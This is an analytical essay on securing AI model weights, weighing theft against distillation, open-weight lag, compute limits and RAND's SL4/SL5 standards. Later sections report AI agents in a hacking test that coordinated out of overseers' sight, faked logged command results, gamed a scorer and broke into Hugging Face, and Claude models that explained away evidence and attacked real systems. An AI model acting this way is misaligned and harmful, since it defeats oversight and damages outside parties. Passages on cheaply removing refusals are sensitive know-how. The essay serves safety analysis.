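Even weak outside defences can raise the survival share considerably. Suppose that 100 people try to use a model for an attack. The developer's safeguards stop 30 of them, and outside defences stop one in seven of the other 70, for a total of 40. After a theft, the developer's safeguards stop nobody, but outside defences stop one in seven of all 100, or about 14.3 on average. The survival share is 14.3 out of 40, or about 0.36.

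If the developer's safeguards had stopped 90 people instead of 30, outside defences would have stopped one or two more, for a total of about 91. After the theft, outside defences would still stop only 14, so the survival share would be about 0.16. A theft therefore removes more protection when the developer's own safeguards are better. The example may understate the damage because it keeps the number of attempts the same, and a leaked model without safeguards might attract more.

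| Measure | What a theft does to it | Strength of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Filters, monitoring and account bans | The stolen copy runs without them | Very strong: follows from how they work |
| Refusals from safety training | A skilled thief can remove nearly all of them cheaply, with little lost ability | Strong up to 70 billion parameters, one study at 320 billion, little on closed frontier models |
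| Training against tampering | Delays a determined thief slightly | Fairly strong: independent tests, mostly on small models |
| Dangerous knowledge left out of training | Lasts well against fine-tuning, but the thief can supply documents | Moderate: good results at 6.9 billion parameters, no clear benefit in gpt-oss-120b |
| Alignment that makes the model dependable | A state would probably try to keep it but might damage it by accident | Weak: mostly reasoning about incentives |
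| Alignment that makes the model refuse to join in aggression | A thief planning aggression would try to remove it | Moderate: by analogy with other refusals |
| AI control and other operating procedures | The thief has to rebuild them and may not bother | Very weak: no observed cases |
| Company commitments | They don't bind the thief | Very strong: follows from what they are |
| Criminal law | Still applies, with little force against a foreign state | Strong that it applies, weak on how much harm it would prevent |
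| Chip controls | Still limit large-scale use, but not a few copies | Moderate on the limit, weak on harm prevented |
| Screening of DNA orders | Still works at sellers that check | Strong that it applies, weak on harm prevented |
| Patched software | Stays patched, while unpatched systems remain exposed | Strong for known flaws, weak on harm prevented overall |

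## Whether secured weights keep the capability from others

Secure weights protect other safety work only while careless people can't get an equally capable model another way. Muffett thinks they soon will. RAND had written that protecting frontier models would become more important as the models improved, and he replies that it will become less important. He bases this on earlier attempts to control the source code of the Unix operating system, cryptography, and the copying of music and films.

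Muffett's main example is Unix. AT&T owned it, but universities needed the source code for research, so AT&T and other vendors supplied it under severe legal restrictions. People largely ignored the restrictions and passed copies around from about 1975 to about 1995, when Linux, a free system whose code anyone could read and change, became a credible replacement. The owners of commercial Unix began to compete seriously only about a decade later, which was too late. Muffett concludes that AI developers should give their models away and stay ahead by innovating faster. He would apply RAND's security advice to a company's personnel database, but considers it useless for weights.

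AT&T lost control of Unix because people copied its code and other programmers then wrote Linux, which made that code unnecessary. Better security might have stopped the copying, but it couldn't have stopped anyone from writing Linux.

The comparison with copied software and music is fairly weak, because AT&T gave its source code to universities and record companies sell a copy of the music to every customer, whereas customers of a closed model receive only its answers. Brundage prefers to compare weights to the private keys behind internet encryption, which are worth billions of dollars to a thief and are routinely protected by companies. Cryptography spread partly because an encryption method can fit on a few pages, but a frontier model takes up terabytes.

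Replacement is the bigger threat to the multiplier argument, but replacing a frontier model takes far more computing power than writing Linux did. Programmers could write an operating system on ordinary computers. Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, estimates that training Kimi K2.5, an open-weight model from Moonshot AI, took 5.8 × 10²⁴ arithmetic operations. A single AI chip doing 400 trillion useful operations a second would take about 460 years to do that many.

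Securing weights keeps the capability from hobbyists but not from well-funded companies, which can train their own models. Catching up may also take much less computation than leading. Kimi K2.5 came within two points of GPT-5 on Epoch's capability index less than six months after GPT-5's release. Epoch estimates that Kimi K2.5 took less than a tenth as much computation to train as GPT-5, though it calls its figure for GPT-5 speculative.

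Muffett also points out that people now run models with 671 billion parameters on $1,500 PCs. Such a machine might slowly answer one person's questions, but it couldn't run thousands of copies at once. Open-weight models have also grown. Kimi K3, which Moonshot released in July 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters, according to Tunguz.

Unix stayed valuable for about 20 years before Linux replaced it. If securing weights could keep a dangerous capability from careless people for that long, it would be worth a great deal, even if the secret eventually lost its value. Muffett's argument therefore depends on how quickly others develop the same capability.

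### The lag of open-weight models

Edwards and Emberson (2026), in *Open models lag state-of-the-art closed models by 4 months*, compared open-weight and closed models using Epoch's index, which combines results from many benchmarks into one score. Between January and late May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months, or 8 points on the index, behind the best closed ones. In October 2025, Epoch had estimated the lag at three months.

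Individual models can be further behind. Kimi K2.6, released on 20 April 2026, scored 151.6 on the index. Google's closed Gemini 3 Pro, released five months earlier, scored 153.5, so Kimi K2.6 was at least five months behind by this measure. But Epoch's range of plausible scores for Kimi K2.6, 148.4 to 159.3, includes the scores of both GPT-5, from August 2025, and GPT-5.5, from April 2026.

A lag calculated this way is the age of the closed model that an open one has just matched. The value of security depends on how long open models will take to match today's best closed model, which could be longer than that lag. Edwards and Emberson compare the average gap of 8 points to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, a step that took OpenAI more than eight months. If open-weight developers improve at that pace, they will also need about eight months to make up 8 points.

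A different index gives a similar result. Using data from 17 June 2026, *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026) found that the open-weight GLM-5.2 scored about 51, matching the closed GPT-5.4, which had come out 3.4 months earlier. Claude Fable 5 already scored 60.

The UK AI Security Institute estimated in July 2026 that open-weight models were four to seven months behind in hacking. The lag varies with the task. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* gives a lag of about seven months on a test of reasoning about photographs of half-built furniture.

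Benchmarks may make open-weight models look closer to the frontier than they are. Test questions can get into training data, and a company trying to catch up has a strong reason to train for the tests that customers read about. But the newest open-weight models also seem useful for real work. Cloutier, Kan and colleagues write in *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (2026) that nobody used DeepSeek's R1, the open-weight model that drew wide attention in January 2025, for economically valuable work. By August 2026, they thought GLM 5.3 and Kimi K3 could do many of the coding tasks and long autonomous tasks that had made Anthropic rich.

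These comparisons use release dates, but a developer has a working model for weeks or months before releasing it. A thief who takes the model straight after training therefore gains more time than the lag between releases. Rival companies also have unreleased models, which may be closer to the frontier than any they have released.

### What a few months are worth

If rivals soon catch up anyway, stealing the weights gives the thief the capability some months early. If a developer finishes a model in January and an equally capable open-weight model appears in July, someone who steals the weights in January gets the capability six months early. A theft in May gains two months, and one in August gains nothing. The newest models therefore need the most protection, and guarding an old one may achieve very little.

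Some models might stay exclusive for longer. Brundage expects that some weights will always be worth protecting, for instance because a developer trained the model on very sensitive data. Companies that now publish their models might also stop once those models become dangerous enough. Others could still catch up, but criminals couldn't simply download their models.

How much harm a delay prevents depends on when defenders start to prepare. Suppose that criminals with a model can carry out two serious attacks a month until defenders have fixed the weaknesses it exploits, and that the fixes take a year. Suppose also that defenders start work on the day the developer finishes the model. Criminals who steal it that day can carry out 24 attacks, while criminals who have to wait six months for an open-weight equivalent can carry out 12.

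But suppose the defenders do nothing until the first attack and then take a year to respond. The criminals carry out 24 attacks whether or not they steal the weights, and the theft only lets them start six months earlier. Security, which halved the harm in the first case, now only delays it, though the delay still has value because it gives people six more months without attacks.

*Open Questions On Open Weights* argues that if closed models are safe and open ones dangerous, the closed models' lead would give people time to prepare and plan. But it also argues that the public hates to make any sacrifice before a disaster and reacts strongly, perhaps too strongly, after the first small one. A developer that wants its security to improve safety therefore can't rely on governments to act early, though it can start reporting software flaws itself from the first day.

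A lead of a few months also matters more at some times than at others. If a model can do much of the work of AI research, those months could decide who leads from then on, which is why Aschenbrenner worries so much about the theft of such a model. A thief who can't steal each new model as well has to find another way to keep up.

### Copying a model through its answers

Securing a strong model's weights doesn't prevent distillation. A distiller can train a weaker model to imitate its answers, and can also have the strong model grade the weaker one's attempts and reward the good ones.

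In *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese developers of distilling Claude on a large scale. It counted more than 150,000 exchanges with Claude by DeepSeek, 3.4 million by Moonshot and 13 million by MiniMax, through about 24,000 fraudulent accounts. DeepSeek allegedly asked Claude to write out the reasoning that might have led to a finished answer, which produced examples of step-by-step thinking. Anthropic doesn't sell access to Claude in China, and it said the companies had used resellers that run networks of fraudulent accounts. One such network ran more than 20,000 accounts at once.

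Anthropic made its accusation against Alibaba in a letter of 10 June to Tim Scott and Elizabeth Warren, the leading Republican and Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee. Music Business Worldwide's *Anthropic, fighting lawsuits over alleged copying of song lyrics, accuses Alibaba* quotes the letter, which calls the campaign "the largest known distillation attack on Anthropic to date". According to the letter, operators linked to Alibaba used almost 25,000 fraudulent accounts for more than 28.8 million exchanges between 22 April and 5 June. That is about 640,000 exchanges a day. If the operators spread them evenly, each account sent about 26 requests a day, which looks like the activity of an ordinary busy customer.

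In September, the NSA, CISA and FBI reported in *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies* (2026) that DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI had taken billions of tokens from American models since at least late 2024, likely with the Chinese government's knowledge. The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy. They also said Moonshot had used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3.

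The evidence for these accusations is firmer on the number of requests than on who sent them. Anthropic can count requests in its own records, though outsiders can't check the total. It inferred the senders from internet addresses, payment patterns and other details of the requests, some of which matched the public profiles of senior Moonshot staff. It said it had high confidence in its February findings. It caught MiniMax before the company released the model it was training, and checked the timing against MiniMax's public plans.

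Anthropic also has an interest in the outcome, since it used the Alibaba letter to ask Congress for tighter chip controls and penalties for distillation. Alibaba did not immediately respond to a request for comment, according to a report carried by Euronext. When the White House made a similar accusation in April, the Chinese embassy called it "pure slander", PC Gamer reported.

The agencies' advisory contains at least one confusing claim. It lists GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 among the models DeepSeek distilled between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. GPT-5 came out in August 2025 and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in late September. DeepSeek released later versions of V3, but that doesn't explain the dates. The advisory's list for Moonshot also includes gpt-oss-20b, whose weights OpenAI had published. These problems are a reason to be cautious about the advisory's details, but they don't make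 its main accusation false, and the agencies may have classified evidence.

The accusations extend beyond Chinese companies. Engadget's *US authorities accuse Chinese AI companies of industrial-scale campaigns* also reports OpenAI's statement that Elon Musk admitted under cross-examination to using OpenAI's output to train xAI's models. If that account is accurate, Musk's admission is stronger evidence than a rival's analysis of its own traffic.

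### How much ability distillation transfers

Even if the accusations are true, they don't establish how much the distillers gained. To measure that, someone would have to train the same model twice, once with the collected answers and once without, and nobody seems to have published such a test for the models in dispute.

If each of Alibaba's alleged exchanges produced 1,000 tokens, the total would be about 29 billion, while the first stage of a large model's training usually uses trillions. The answers could therefore teach Alibaba's model particular skills, such as planning a long programming task, but the company would still have to train a strong model of its own first.

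The White House acknowledged in an April memo that models made by distillation "do not replicate the full performance of the original" (quoted in Defense One, 2026). Digital Policy Alert's *White House Office of Science and Technology Policy issued memorandum* adds that, according to the memo, these models can still perform comparably on selected benchmarks and cost less.

Brundage had made a similar point soon after OpenAI released GPT-4.5 in early 2025. Some people asked why anyone should protect weights if a rival can distil the model. He replied that R1 still did worse than OpenAI's best models on various benchmarks, even if DeepSeek had partly distilled it from OpenAI's o1, which he hadn't seen conclusively demonstrated. He expected attackers to sometimes still want the actual weights, for example when the choice of starting model matters a lot.

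The evidence since then mostly supports him, though the difference may be small. If the accusations are accurate, the distillers have collected tens of millions of answers from the best American models, yet the best open-weight models are still several months behind. But they might be much further behind without distillation. Anthropic argues that these companies' rapid progress depends in significant part on what they took from American models. If so, stopping distillation would lengthen the lag, and each secured model's capabilities would stay exclusive for longer.

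Distillation also can't start until the distiller can use the model. When Anthropic released a new model during MiniMax's campaign, MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to it within 24 hours. MiniMax couldn't have done this while only Anthropic's staff had access, but a thief who got inside the company could have taken the weights then. Weight security therefore matters most before release, when distillation isn't possible.

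Account checks and monitoring are the main ways to limit distillation after a model is released. Help Net Security's *Chinese AI firms are siphoning capabilities from American models, CISA warns* (2026) reports that the agencies also advised companies to give suspected distillers altered answers, or to move them to a weaker model without telling them. Brundage thought it would be hard to defend against distillation without making a product less useful. An honest customer mistaken for a distiller would get worse answers and might never find out why.

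Distillation can also remove safeguards. Anthropic warned that models made by illicit distillation are unlikely to keep the protections of the original. The distiller chooses which answers to train on and can leave out the refusals. DeepSeek allegedly used Claude to write answers that avoided topics censored in China. A dangerous capability could therefore spread without the developer's safeguards even if nobody stole the weights.

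### What a thief still lacks

Someone who steals weights gets one finished model without the training data, the experiments that failed, or the methods the developer will use for the next version. The weights also don't include the surrounding software, such as tools for searching and programming, or methods for getting better answers by running the model for longer. A capable thief could probably rebuild much of that software, but the model might perform worse at first.

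*Open Questions On Open Weights* recalls that some people objected in 2016 to OpenAI's original plan to share its work openly. They assumed that powerful AI would consist of algorithms that could leak, so anyone with a copy could run a leading lab. That became less likely as chips and training grew more important. The paper says that someone who has only a model's weights today can use the model but not improve on it. This is slightly too strong, since fine-tuning can improve a model at particular tasks, but it is about right for training a better successor.

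Stolen algorithmic secrets help a rival in different ways from stolen weights. If a rival with 10,000 chips steals a method that halves the computation needed for training, it can train every later model as if it had 20,000 chips. But it gains nothing until it finishes a training run. A stolen model is useful as soon as the thief can run it, then gradually falls behind newer models. A rival that stole both could use the model immediately and the method until someone found a better one.

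Brundage suspects that protecting a large share of such easily memorized secrets would cost too much, and he would concentrate on protecting weights. The secrets are valuable only because people use them on computing hardware, which governments can control fairly well, and because they lead to better weights or better ways of using those weights.

Banerjee thinks that anyone able to steal a model's weights has probably stolen many of the developer's secrets too. He adds that if a developer trained a model on its internal documents, a thief might be able to learn the developer's methods by asking the model about them. Keeping such documents out of the training data could reduce that risk, though the model might then be less useful to the developer's own researchers.

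### How many copies a thief can run

The thief also needs chips to run the model. A stolen model as large as Kimi K3, with 2.8 trillion parameters stored at one byte each, would fill 35 chips with 80 gigabytes of memory each, and working memory would bring the total to 40. If each chip produces 250 tokens a second and an AI agent working without a break uses 50, the 40 chips can run 200 agents at once. Renting them at an assumed $2 per chip per hour would cost about $58,000 a month.

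The table compares three thieves on two jobs. The small job, such as searching one bank's software for weaknesses, takes 10,000 hours of agents' work. The large one, such as a major AI research programme, takes 50 million. All the figures are invented.

| Thief | Chips | Agents at once | Small job | Large job |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Criminal group | 40 | 200 | 2 days | 29 years |
| Rival company | 4,000 | 20,000 | 30 minutes | 3½ months |
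| State | 40,000 | 200,000 | 3 minutes | 10 days |

The criminal group can finish the small job within days of the theft. The other two could do it faster, but that makes little difference. The criminal group can't do the large job in any useful time. The company could, but it would need most of the four months by which open-weight models lag. These times assume that the agents can divide the work perfectly and never have to wait. Real research would take longer, partly because the agents would have to share the chips with the models they were testing.

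A thief can get more out of the same hardware, for example by storing each parameter in half a byte instead of one, which would halve the memory needed for the weights but might reduce quality. The developer can use such methods too, and it may have many more chips. With 400,000 chips, it could do the large job in about a day.

Chips may also be hard to find. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that demand for tokens appears to be growing much faster than supply. A criminal group would have to compete with paying customers for rented chips, and a state would have to divert chips from other work. The delay could be serious for someone who needs 40,000 chips but would be slight for someone who needs 40.

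### States, companies and criminals

A state with a strong AI industry can probably make the most use of stolen weights, though it also has the best alternatives to stealing them. It may have tens of thousands of chips, and its own companies may be only months behind. Stealing an old model would gain it little. Stealing an unreleased model could save it those months plus the time left until release, and if the model could speed up AI research, the state might have enough chips to use it for that. A state with few chips and no leading AI companies would save more time by stealing weights, but could do less with them.

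For a rival company, distillation looks more attractive than theft, because a company selling its own product would struggle to explain where a stolen model came from. Collecting a model's answers for distillation may break a competitor's terms of service, but the law is less clear about this than about breaking into a data centre. Kevin Wolf, a former American export-control official, told Fortune (2026) that querying a model over the internet "is not exporting the model". The company could also hire people who already know the methods, and securing the weights does little to stop either hiring or distillation.

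Criminal groups mostly can't train a frontier model or run a distillation campaign with 25,000 accounts. Unless they steal the weights, they have to wait until someone publishes an equally capable model. If published models stay four to seven months behind in hacking, security could keep the newest hacking abilities from these groups for about that long. The delay helps a bank that updates its software in time, but not a hospital that hasn't installed updates for a year.

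Few such groups could steal a model from a well-defended lab, so they would usually depend on another thief to publish or sell it. If an employee posted the weights online, they would have the model at once and could use it with 40 rented chips. They would still have to wait for an open-weight equivalent if the thief were an intelligence service that kept its copy secret.

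## Harm that needs no theft

Criminals and spies who can't get a model's weights can still open an account with its developer. In November 2025, Anthropic reported that hackers it linked to the Chinese state had used Claude to try to break into about 30 organisations, and had succeeded in a few cases. They sent their requests to Anthropic's servers, as any customer would, so they didn't need the weights.

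Guarding the weight file does not prevent this kind of misuse. Filters, monitoring and account bans can help, and they remain just as useful against it even if someone else steals a copy of the weights the same day. Anthropic could ban the hackers' accounts once it found them.

The claim that a theft cancels all other safety measures leaves out the harm a model can do from its developer's own servers. Customers or the developer's staff can cause this harm, and so can the model itself, as in the failure to align superintelligence that one of Stein-Perlman's critics raised.

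### Danger before release

METR's essay *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* (January 2025) deals mainly with danger from an AI company's own staff and models. METR evaluates AI models independently of the companies that build them. At the time, AI companies' safety policies centred on testing a model before its release. This makes sense if most of the danger comes from customers, and METR agreed that such tests can prevent a lot of customer misuse.

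A powerful model can endanger outsiders as soon as it exists. Someone may steal it, or employees may misuse it in secret. The model may also pursue aims that nobody intended, such as by sabotaging research or copying its weights to other machines, and it could start doing so during training. A test just before release comes too late if the company has already been using the model for months.

METR therefore asked developers both to secure their weights before building more powerful models and to develop better ways of monitoring what their staff and models do inside the company. It also asked for earlier tests of dangerous abilities and more openness with the public, though it accepted that openness sometimes conflicts with security.

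METR points out that after discovering a danger, a developer can withdraw its model from customers or stop using it internally, which ends the harm from that use. The risk of theft remains as long as the developer keeps the weights, which makes security especially important. But METR presented theft as one of three dangers and didn't claim that the other two mattered only if the weights were secure.

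Staff can do things with a model that customers can't, because they often test helpful-only versions. Transformer's *Internal AI deployments have people worried. OpenAI’s escaping models show why* gives two hypothetical examples. A malicious employee could use a well-behaved model to hand its own weights to a foreign government or, without stealing anything, could remove a model's safety filters and get it to run a massive cyberattack.

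A model could also do damage unnoticed inside the company that developed it. Developers increasingly use their models to write the code for new ones, so a model could hide inconvenient results or steer researchers towards approaches that won't work. AI control is meant to catch this, whereas filters for dangerous customer requests wouldn't.

Outsiders can't easily check how well companies handle these risks. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to report on the risks of internal use, normally every three months. However, they can file the reports privately, and the law sets no minimum standard for the safety practices they describe.

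### The attack on Hugging Face

In July 2026, OpenAI was testing how well several of its models could hack. It ran them as agents, meaning copies that plan and carry out a task without step-by-step instructions. The agents were supposed to have no access to the internet or to each other. Each had to exploit a specific software flaw and retrieve a hidden string of characters as proof.

Two people from METR and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI investigating what went wrong. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), about 1,200 agents found a way to communicate through a shared internal service and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack on Hugging Face. Most of the agents ran on an unreleased research model that OpenAI had trained to be highly persistent, and some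 on GPT-5.6 Sol.

Many of the agents had tasks that were probably impossible. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) reports that the test had 898 tasks, including 198 that none of the company's models had ever solved. Those 198 made up 93 per cent of the tasks that agents discussed with each other.

The agents soon worked out how to produce the correct strings without doing the hacking, but they believed an automated scorer would also check how they got them. METR concluded that the agents attacked Hugging Face mainly to learn how the scorer worked. OpenAI's version of the test didn't include such a check, so the attack didn't improve their scores.

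Between 11 and 13 July, the agents took credentials, private code and some private data from Hugging Face. By 19 July they had also gained full administrator access to one of OpenAI's own research clusters.

Some agents recognised that the attack was wrong and refused to join. Others had doubts but went ahead anyway, in one case after another agent posted the word "GO". METR looked at 533 agents that had been exchanging messages for at least four hours when the attack began, and found that more than 90 per cent quickly joined. Better alignment would have helped here, whether or not anyone had stolen the model.

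OpenAI had several chances to intervene. It says in its technical report that an internal team saw an agent using a message board and reaching the internet in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security alert to agents in the same hacking test, but the people on call advised that there was no need to stop the test. A week later the agents overloaded the shared service. OpenAI rebuilt it and resumed the tests on 7 July. OpenAI didn't connect its agents with the Hugging Face break-in until 20 July, four days after Hugging Face announced it.

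The safeguards OpenAI had left off might have prevented much of this. OpenAI later found that the instructions and software it normally puts around a model could make the model more than 100 times less likely to attack other systems during this test. It also said its current monitoring of models' written reasoning would have alerted the security team more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

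OpenAI made these findings itself, with hindsight, and the agreement with the outside investigators didn't cover how well safeguards worked. Monitoring also depends on accurate records. METR found that agents had faked the recorded results of some of their commands in about 7 per cent of the transcripts it studied, though it saw only small tests of this. OpenAI says none of the attempts it observed affected the logs its monitors use.

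OpenAI shut down the research model and moved its weights to restricted storage. It also isolated its tests more strongly and limited their internet access. It now monitors the written reasoning of models at GPT-5.6 Sol's level or above whenever they use tools in training or testing. Staff should pause the activity if they can't show within 30 minutes that a severe alert is a false alarm. OpenAI is also training its models to stop when a task is impossible and to distrust unauthorised instructions from other agents.

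Some of this slowed OpenAI down. It paused part of the training of its latest models and kept its largest planned training run on hold while it did smaller tests. In August, it said that many jobs involving its next model, Astra, had yet to be moved to more secure systems.

### Anthropic's tests

OpenAI's announcement prompted Anthropic to review 141,006 of its own test runs. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports that Claude models had broken into the systems of three organisations. The tests used an outside partner's computers, which had internet access by mistake, although Claude had been told they didn't. In the worst case, Claude took credentials from a company and gained access to several hundred rows of data.

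Anthropic first described these incidents as closer to an operational failure than an alignment failure, because Claude seemed to believe it was in a simulation. The company later found a fourth break-in, from January 2026, and took a more serious view of the models' behaviour. It concluded that they had tended to explain away evidence that the internet was real, and had been reckless in pursuing their task. When researchers replayed part of Claude Mythos 5's run with clearer signs that the systems were real, the model kept attacking until the evidence was unmistakable.

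In a simulated test based on the incidents, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time, compared with about 30 per cent for two newer models. Anthropic thinks changes in training may explain part of the improvement, but isn't sure how well the results predict behaviour outside a simulation.

OpenAI and Anthropic both attribute the break-ins to models that they or a partner were testing. According to the companies' accounts, no outsider had stolen the weights in any of these cases. Anthropic also says Claude didn't copy itself out in the first three incidents it reported.

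### Keeping models in and thieves out

People who put security first can reply that containing a model takes much of the same work as keeping thieves out. Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) describes several measures that do both. The company reduced the number of people and automated accounts with standing access to systems that hold weights, and set its computing clusters to block all outgoing traffic by default. These changes would make it harder for a thief to copy the weights out and for a misbehaving model to reach the internet.

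If a model copied itself to outside machines, its developer would be in much the same position as after a theft, and other people might find the copy and use it. Supporters of the multiplier argument can therefore count self-copying as a failure of weight security. Control research that prevents self-copying lowers the chance of losing the weights and makes the developer's own copy safer. Security can also prevent some harm that doesn't involve losing the weights, since an intruder might tamper with a model instead of copying it.

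This reply fits the OpenAI case best. The agents got out by exploiting weaknesses in internal services, and better isolation would have hindered both them and a thief who had reached the same services. But some protections against theft would have made little difference. A cap on outgoing traffic can delay copying terabytes by weeks, but an attacker can break into another company's systems with short commands. Restricting access to the weight file wouldn't have helped either, because the agents were already running.

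The reply is weaker for Anthropic's cases. Anthropic says its internal security didn't contribute to the three incidents it reported in July, and guarding its weights better wouldn't have closed the internet connection on a partner's computers. In a separate test by the UK AI Security Institute, Mythos 5 took unauthorised actions on the internet after the testers deliberately gave it access. Isolation can't prevent harm through a connection that the testers want the model to have. Anthropic calls secure infrastructure "only one of several necessary layers of defense".

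Protecting weights from theft does almost nothing to prevent misuse by customers, since the hackers Anthropic reported in 2025 used the same access that it sells to everyone. It may help more with insiders, because restricting who can reach the weights can also restrict who can run a model without its safeguards. But a developer has to let some employees do that for testing, so it needs to monitor how they use the model even if none of them can copy the weights.

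### How much of the danger needs no theft

The share of harm that needs no theft can change which safety work is worth most. In the earlier table, improving security did four times as much good as improving the other measures when theft was 90 per cent likely and completely cancelled those measures.

Suppose that 30 per cent of the harm would come from the developer's own copy, whether or not the weights were stolen, and that the other measures work equally well against both kinds of harm. They would prevent 40 per cent of the harm from the developer's copy but, as in the table, only 4 per cent of the rest. Together, that is nearly 15 per cent of all the harm. Making these measures ten percentage points more effective would prevent a further 3.7 per cent of the total, compared with 2.8 per cent from cutting the chance of theft by ten points.

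The ranking of the two options reverses if more than about 23 per cent of the harm does not require theft. This calculation assumes that security only helps against theft. If security work also keeps the developer's own models contained, it is worth more than calculated.

The Decoder reports that METR has documented dozens more cases of misbehaving agents across the major AI companies, so the July break-ins weren't unique. But nobody can get the real percentage by counting incidents, because such cases, like thefts, become public mainly when a developer discloses them. Of the three organisations in Anthropic's first report, the two that Anthropic had managed to contact hadn't noticed the intrusion. According to Transformer, OpenAI may have had no legal duty to report the Hugging Face attack.

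The July break-ins exposed credentials and private data, but the multiplier argument is about catastrophes, and one catastrophe could do more damage than thousands of such break-ins. The 2026 cases show that a model can harm outsiders while its weights stay with the developer. They don't show how much of the total danger such harm accounts for, which could be a twentieth or most of it.

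## What strong security takes and what it costs

Even if theft accounts for most of the danger, security deserves priority only if a developer can make theft less likely at an acceptable cost. A careless developer may be able to cut the chance of theft by ten percentage points cheaply, but eliminating the last ten points against a top-priority operation by a major state may require equipment that nobody sells yet.

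### What SL4 and SL5 require

SL3 consists largely of strict versions of familiar practices. Few people have access to the weights, and they work through software that makes copying difficult. RAND's SL4, which should stop the ordinary operations of leading intelligence agencies, no longer relies on software or general-purpose hardware at the most critical points. The attackers may know of many software flaws that the vendors haven't found, so the developer needs four independent layers of defence. It isolates the storage that holds the weights, limits the flow of outgoing data with hardware and bans personal devices nearby. It also vets its investors and hires security staff who have dealt with intelligence agencies.

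The attacker at SL5 could be a team of 1,000 specialists with several years and up to $1 billion to spend. The developer keeps the weights on a completely isolated network except when serving customers. Nobody goes near the machines unsupervised. The developer makes its own hardware and software or gets them from an extremely reliable source, and it needs eight independent layers of defence instead of four. Because a machine's timing or radio emissions can give away secrets, RAND suggests adding noise and delays. If something important breaks, engineers can't plug an outside device into the isolated network to fix it.

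RAND left out measures that would need novel research, but developers still couldn't buy two of the items on its list in 2024. The first was confidential computing, which keeps data encrypted in memory and decrypts it only inside a protected part of the chip. RAND's experts overwhelmingly favoured it as a next step, but it wasn't ready for large-scale use. The second was a hardware security module designed for AI. Banks and phone makers use ordinary hardware security modules to work with a secret key without revealing it. An AI version would let people run a model without being able to read its weights.

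The experts disagreed most about the measures that would slow work down most. Some insisted that weights can't be secure unless the developer cuts the number of people with access to the low tens, while others thought this unnecessary or impractical. Some considered a cap on outgoing data extremely useful and nearly harmless to legitimate work, but others thought it would be ineffective and very disruptive.

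These disagreements make it hard to say how much risk an SL5 project would remove. Some experts think SL3 can stop everyone, and if they are right, money spent on SL5 is wasted. Much of it is also wasted if, as others think, nothing can seriously hinder a top-priority state operation. SL5 is worth its price only if it would seriously hinder attackers that SL3 can't stop.

### Progress towards SL5

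The SL5 Task Force, which Thiergart co-leads, now has about 100 people on its technical side. Its first draft standard, *SL5 Standard for AI Security* (Thiergart, Tzfati and colleagues, 2026), focuses on work that developers have to start years in advance, such as constructing buildings and getting chipmakers to change their designs.

In the draft, a developer trains and uses its best models on a network with no outside connections. Within that network, "weight enclaves" hold the weights and run only code that the developer has tested and signed. A physical limit on outgoing data is meant to stop the weights from leaving even if every other defence fails. Staff who need to move more data than the limit allows must carry it on encrypted drives. These restrictions may make it impossible to train one model across several data centres, since the sites normally exchange huge amounts of data. Thiergart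 and colleagues speculate that sites could instead exchange updates once a day on physical drives.

Current chips still leave gaps in security. Nvidia's Blackwell chips have some confidential computing features, but they rely on a separate processor to isolate their memory, and commercial chips generally aren't designed to withstand physical attack. Current chips also can't stop someone from combining several permitted operations to steal the weights. A 2024 research design removes the dependence on the separate processor, but a chipmaker needs years to turn such a feature into a product.

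The draft also leaves open whether a private company can vet its staff well enough without the government's help. The draft is a plan, and the Anthropic and OpenAI security chiefs thanked in it haven't necessarily endorsed it or promised to build anything.

*Securing AI from exfiltration* reports that an organisation called Intelligence Security Lab is developing highly secure computing clusters. Nevo's *A Sprint Toward Security Level 5* proposes a national effort to reach SL5.

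The SL5 Task Force wants labs to be able to reach SL5 by 2028 or 2029 and to put it in place within six months of deciding to. That may be too late, because according to the draft, SL5 is meant mainly to protect a lab that has almost fully automated its AI research, and OpenAI expects automated researchers by 2028. According to the Task Force's *The Security Level 5 Taskforce*, labs on their current path will probably automate AI research before they reach SL5.

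### The thieves companies say they can stop

In May 2025, Anthropic activated its AI Safety Level 3 (ASL-3) safeguards. Before it could rely on them, Anthropic had to evaluate whether it was "highly protected against non-state attackers attempting to steal model weights". The standard covered criminal gangs, terrorist groups and corporate spies, but not state programmes that single out Anthropic or the roughly ten non-state groups with state-level resources.

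That month, Anthropic also narrowed the standard. The old version explicitly excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders", while the new one excluded all sophisticated insiders and everyone a state had compromised. Anthropic (2026) describes this revision as minor in its list of policy changes. One critic suspected that Anthropic made the change because it couldn't meet the old standard in time. The dates fit this suspicion but don't prove it.

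The same critic's stronger point was that an outsider who hacks an employee's computer can do much of what the employee can, so a company that is vulnerable to many insiders is also vulnerable to many outsiders. RAND likewise treats protection against insiders as protection against attackers who pose as them.

A second critic feared that tens or perhaps hundreds of people at the partner companies whose machines run Claude could get at the weights, and that the standard would exclude them as insiders. Someone at Anthropic replied that the standard did cover partners' staff with physical access to the machines but no authorised access to the weights, and thought Anthropic met it. The critic still doubted this. Outsiders can't tell who is right without knowing who has access.

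Anthropic replaced the whole policy in February 2026. Anthropic (2026) said that it had adopted ASL-3 on its own at a reasonable cost, but that the stronger safeguards it had planned for later models might be "outright impossible to implement without collective action". In the old policy, Anthropic had said that the next level of security would protect weights from states, but had not explained how. The new policy separates Anthropic's own plans from its recommendations for the industry. Its security goals are now public targets rather than firm commitments, and Anthropic grades its own progress toward them. One goal was to start "moonshot" research into unconventional kinds of security, which Anthropic had done by April.

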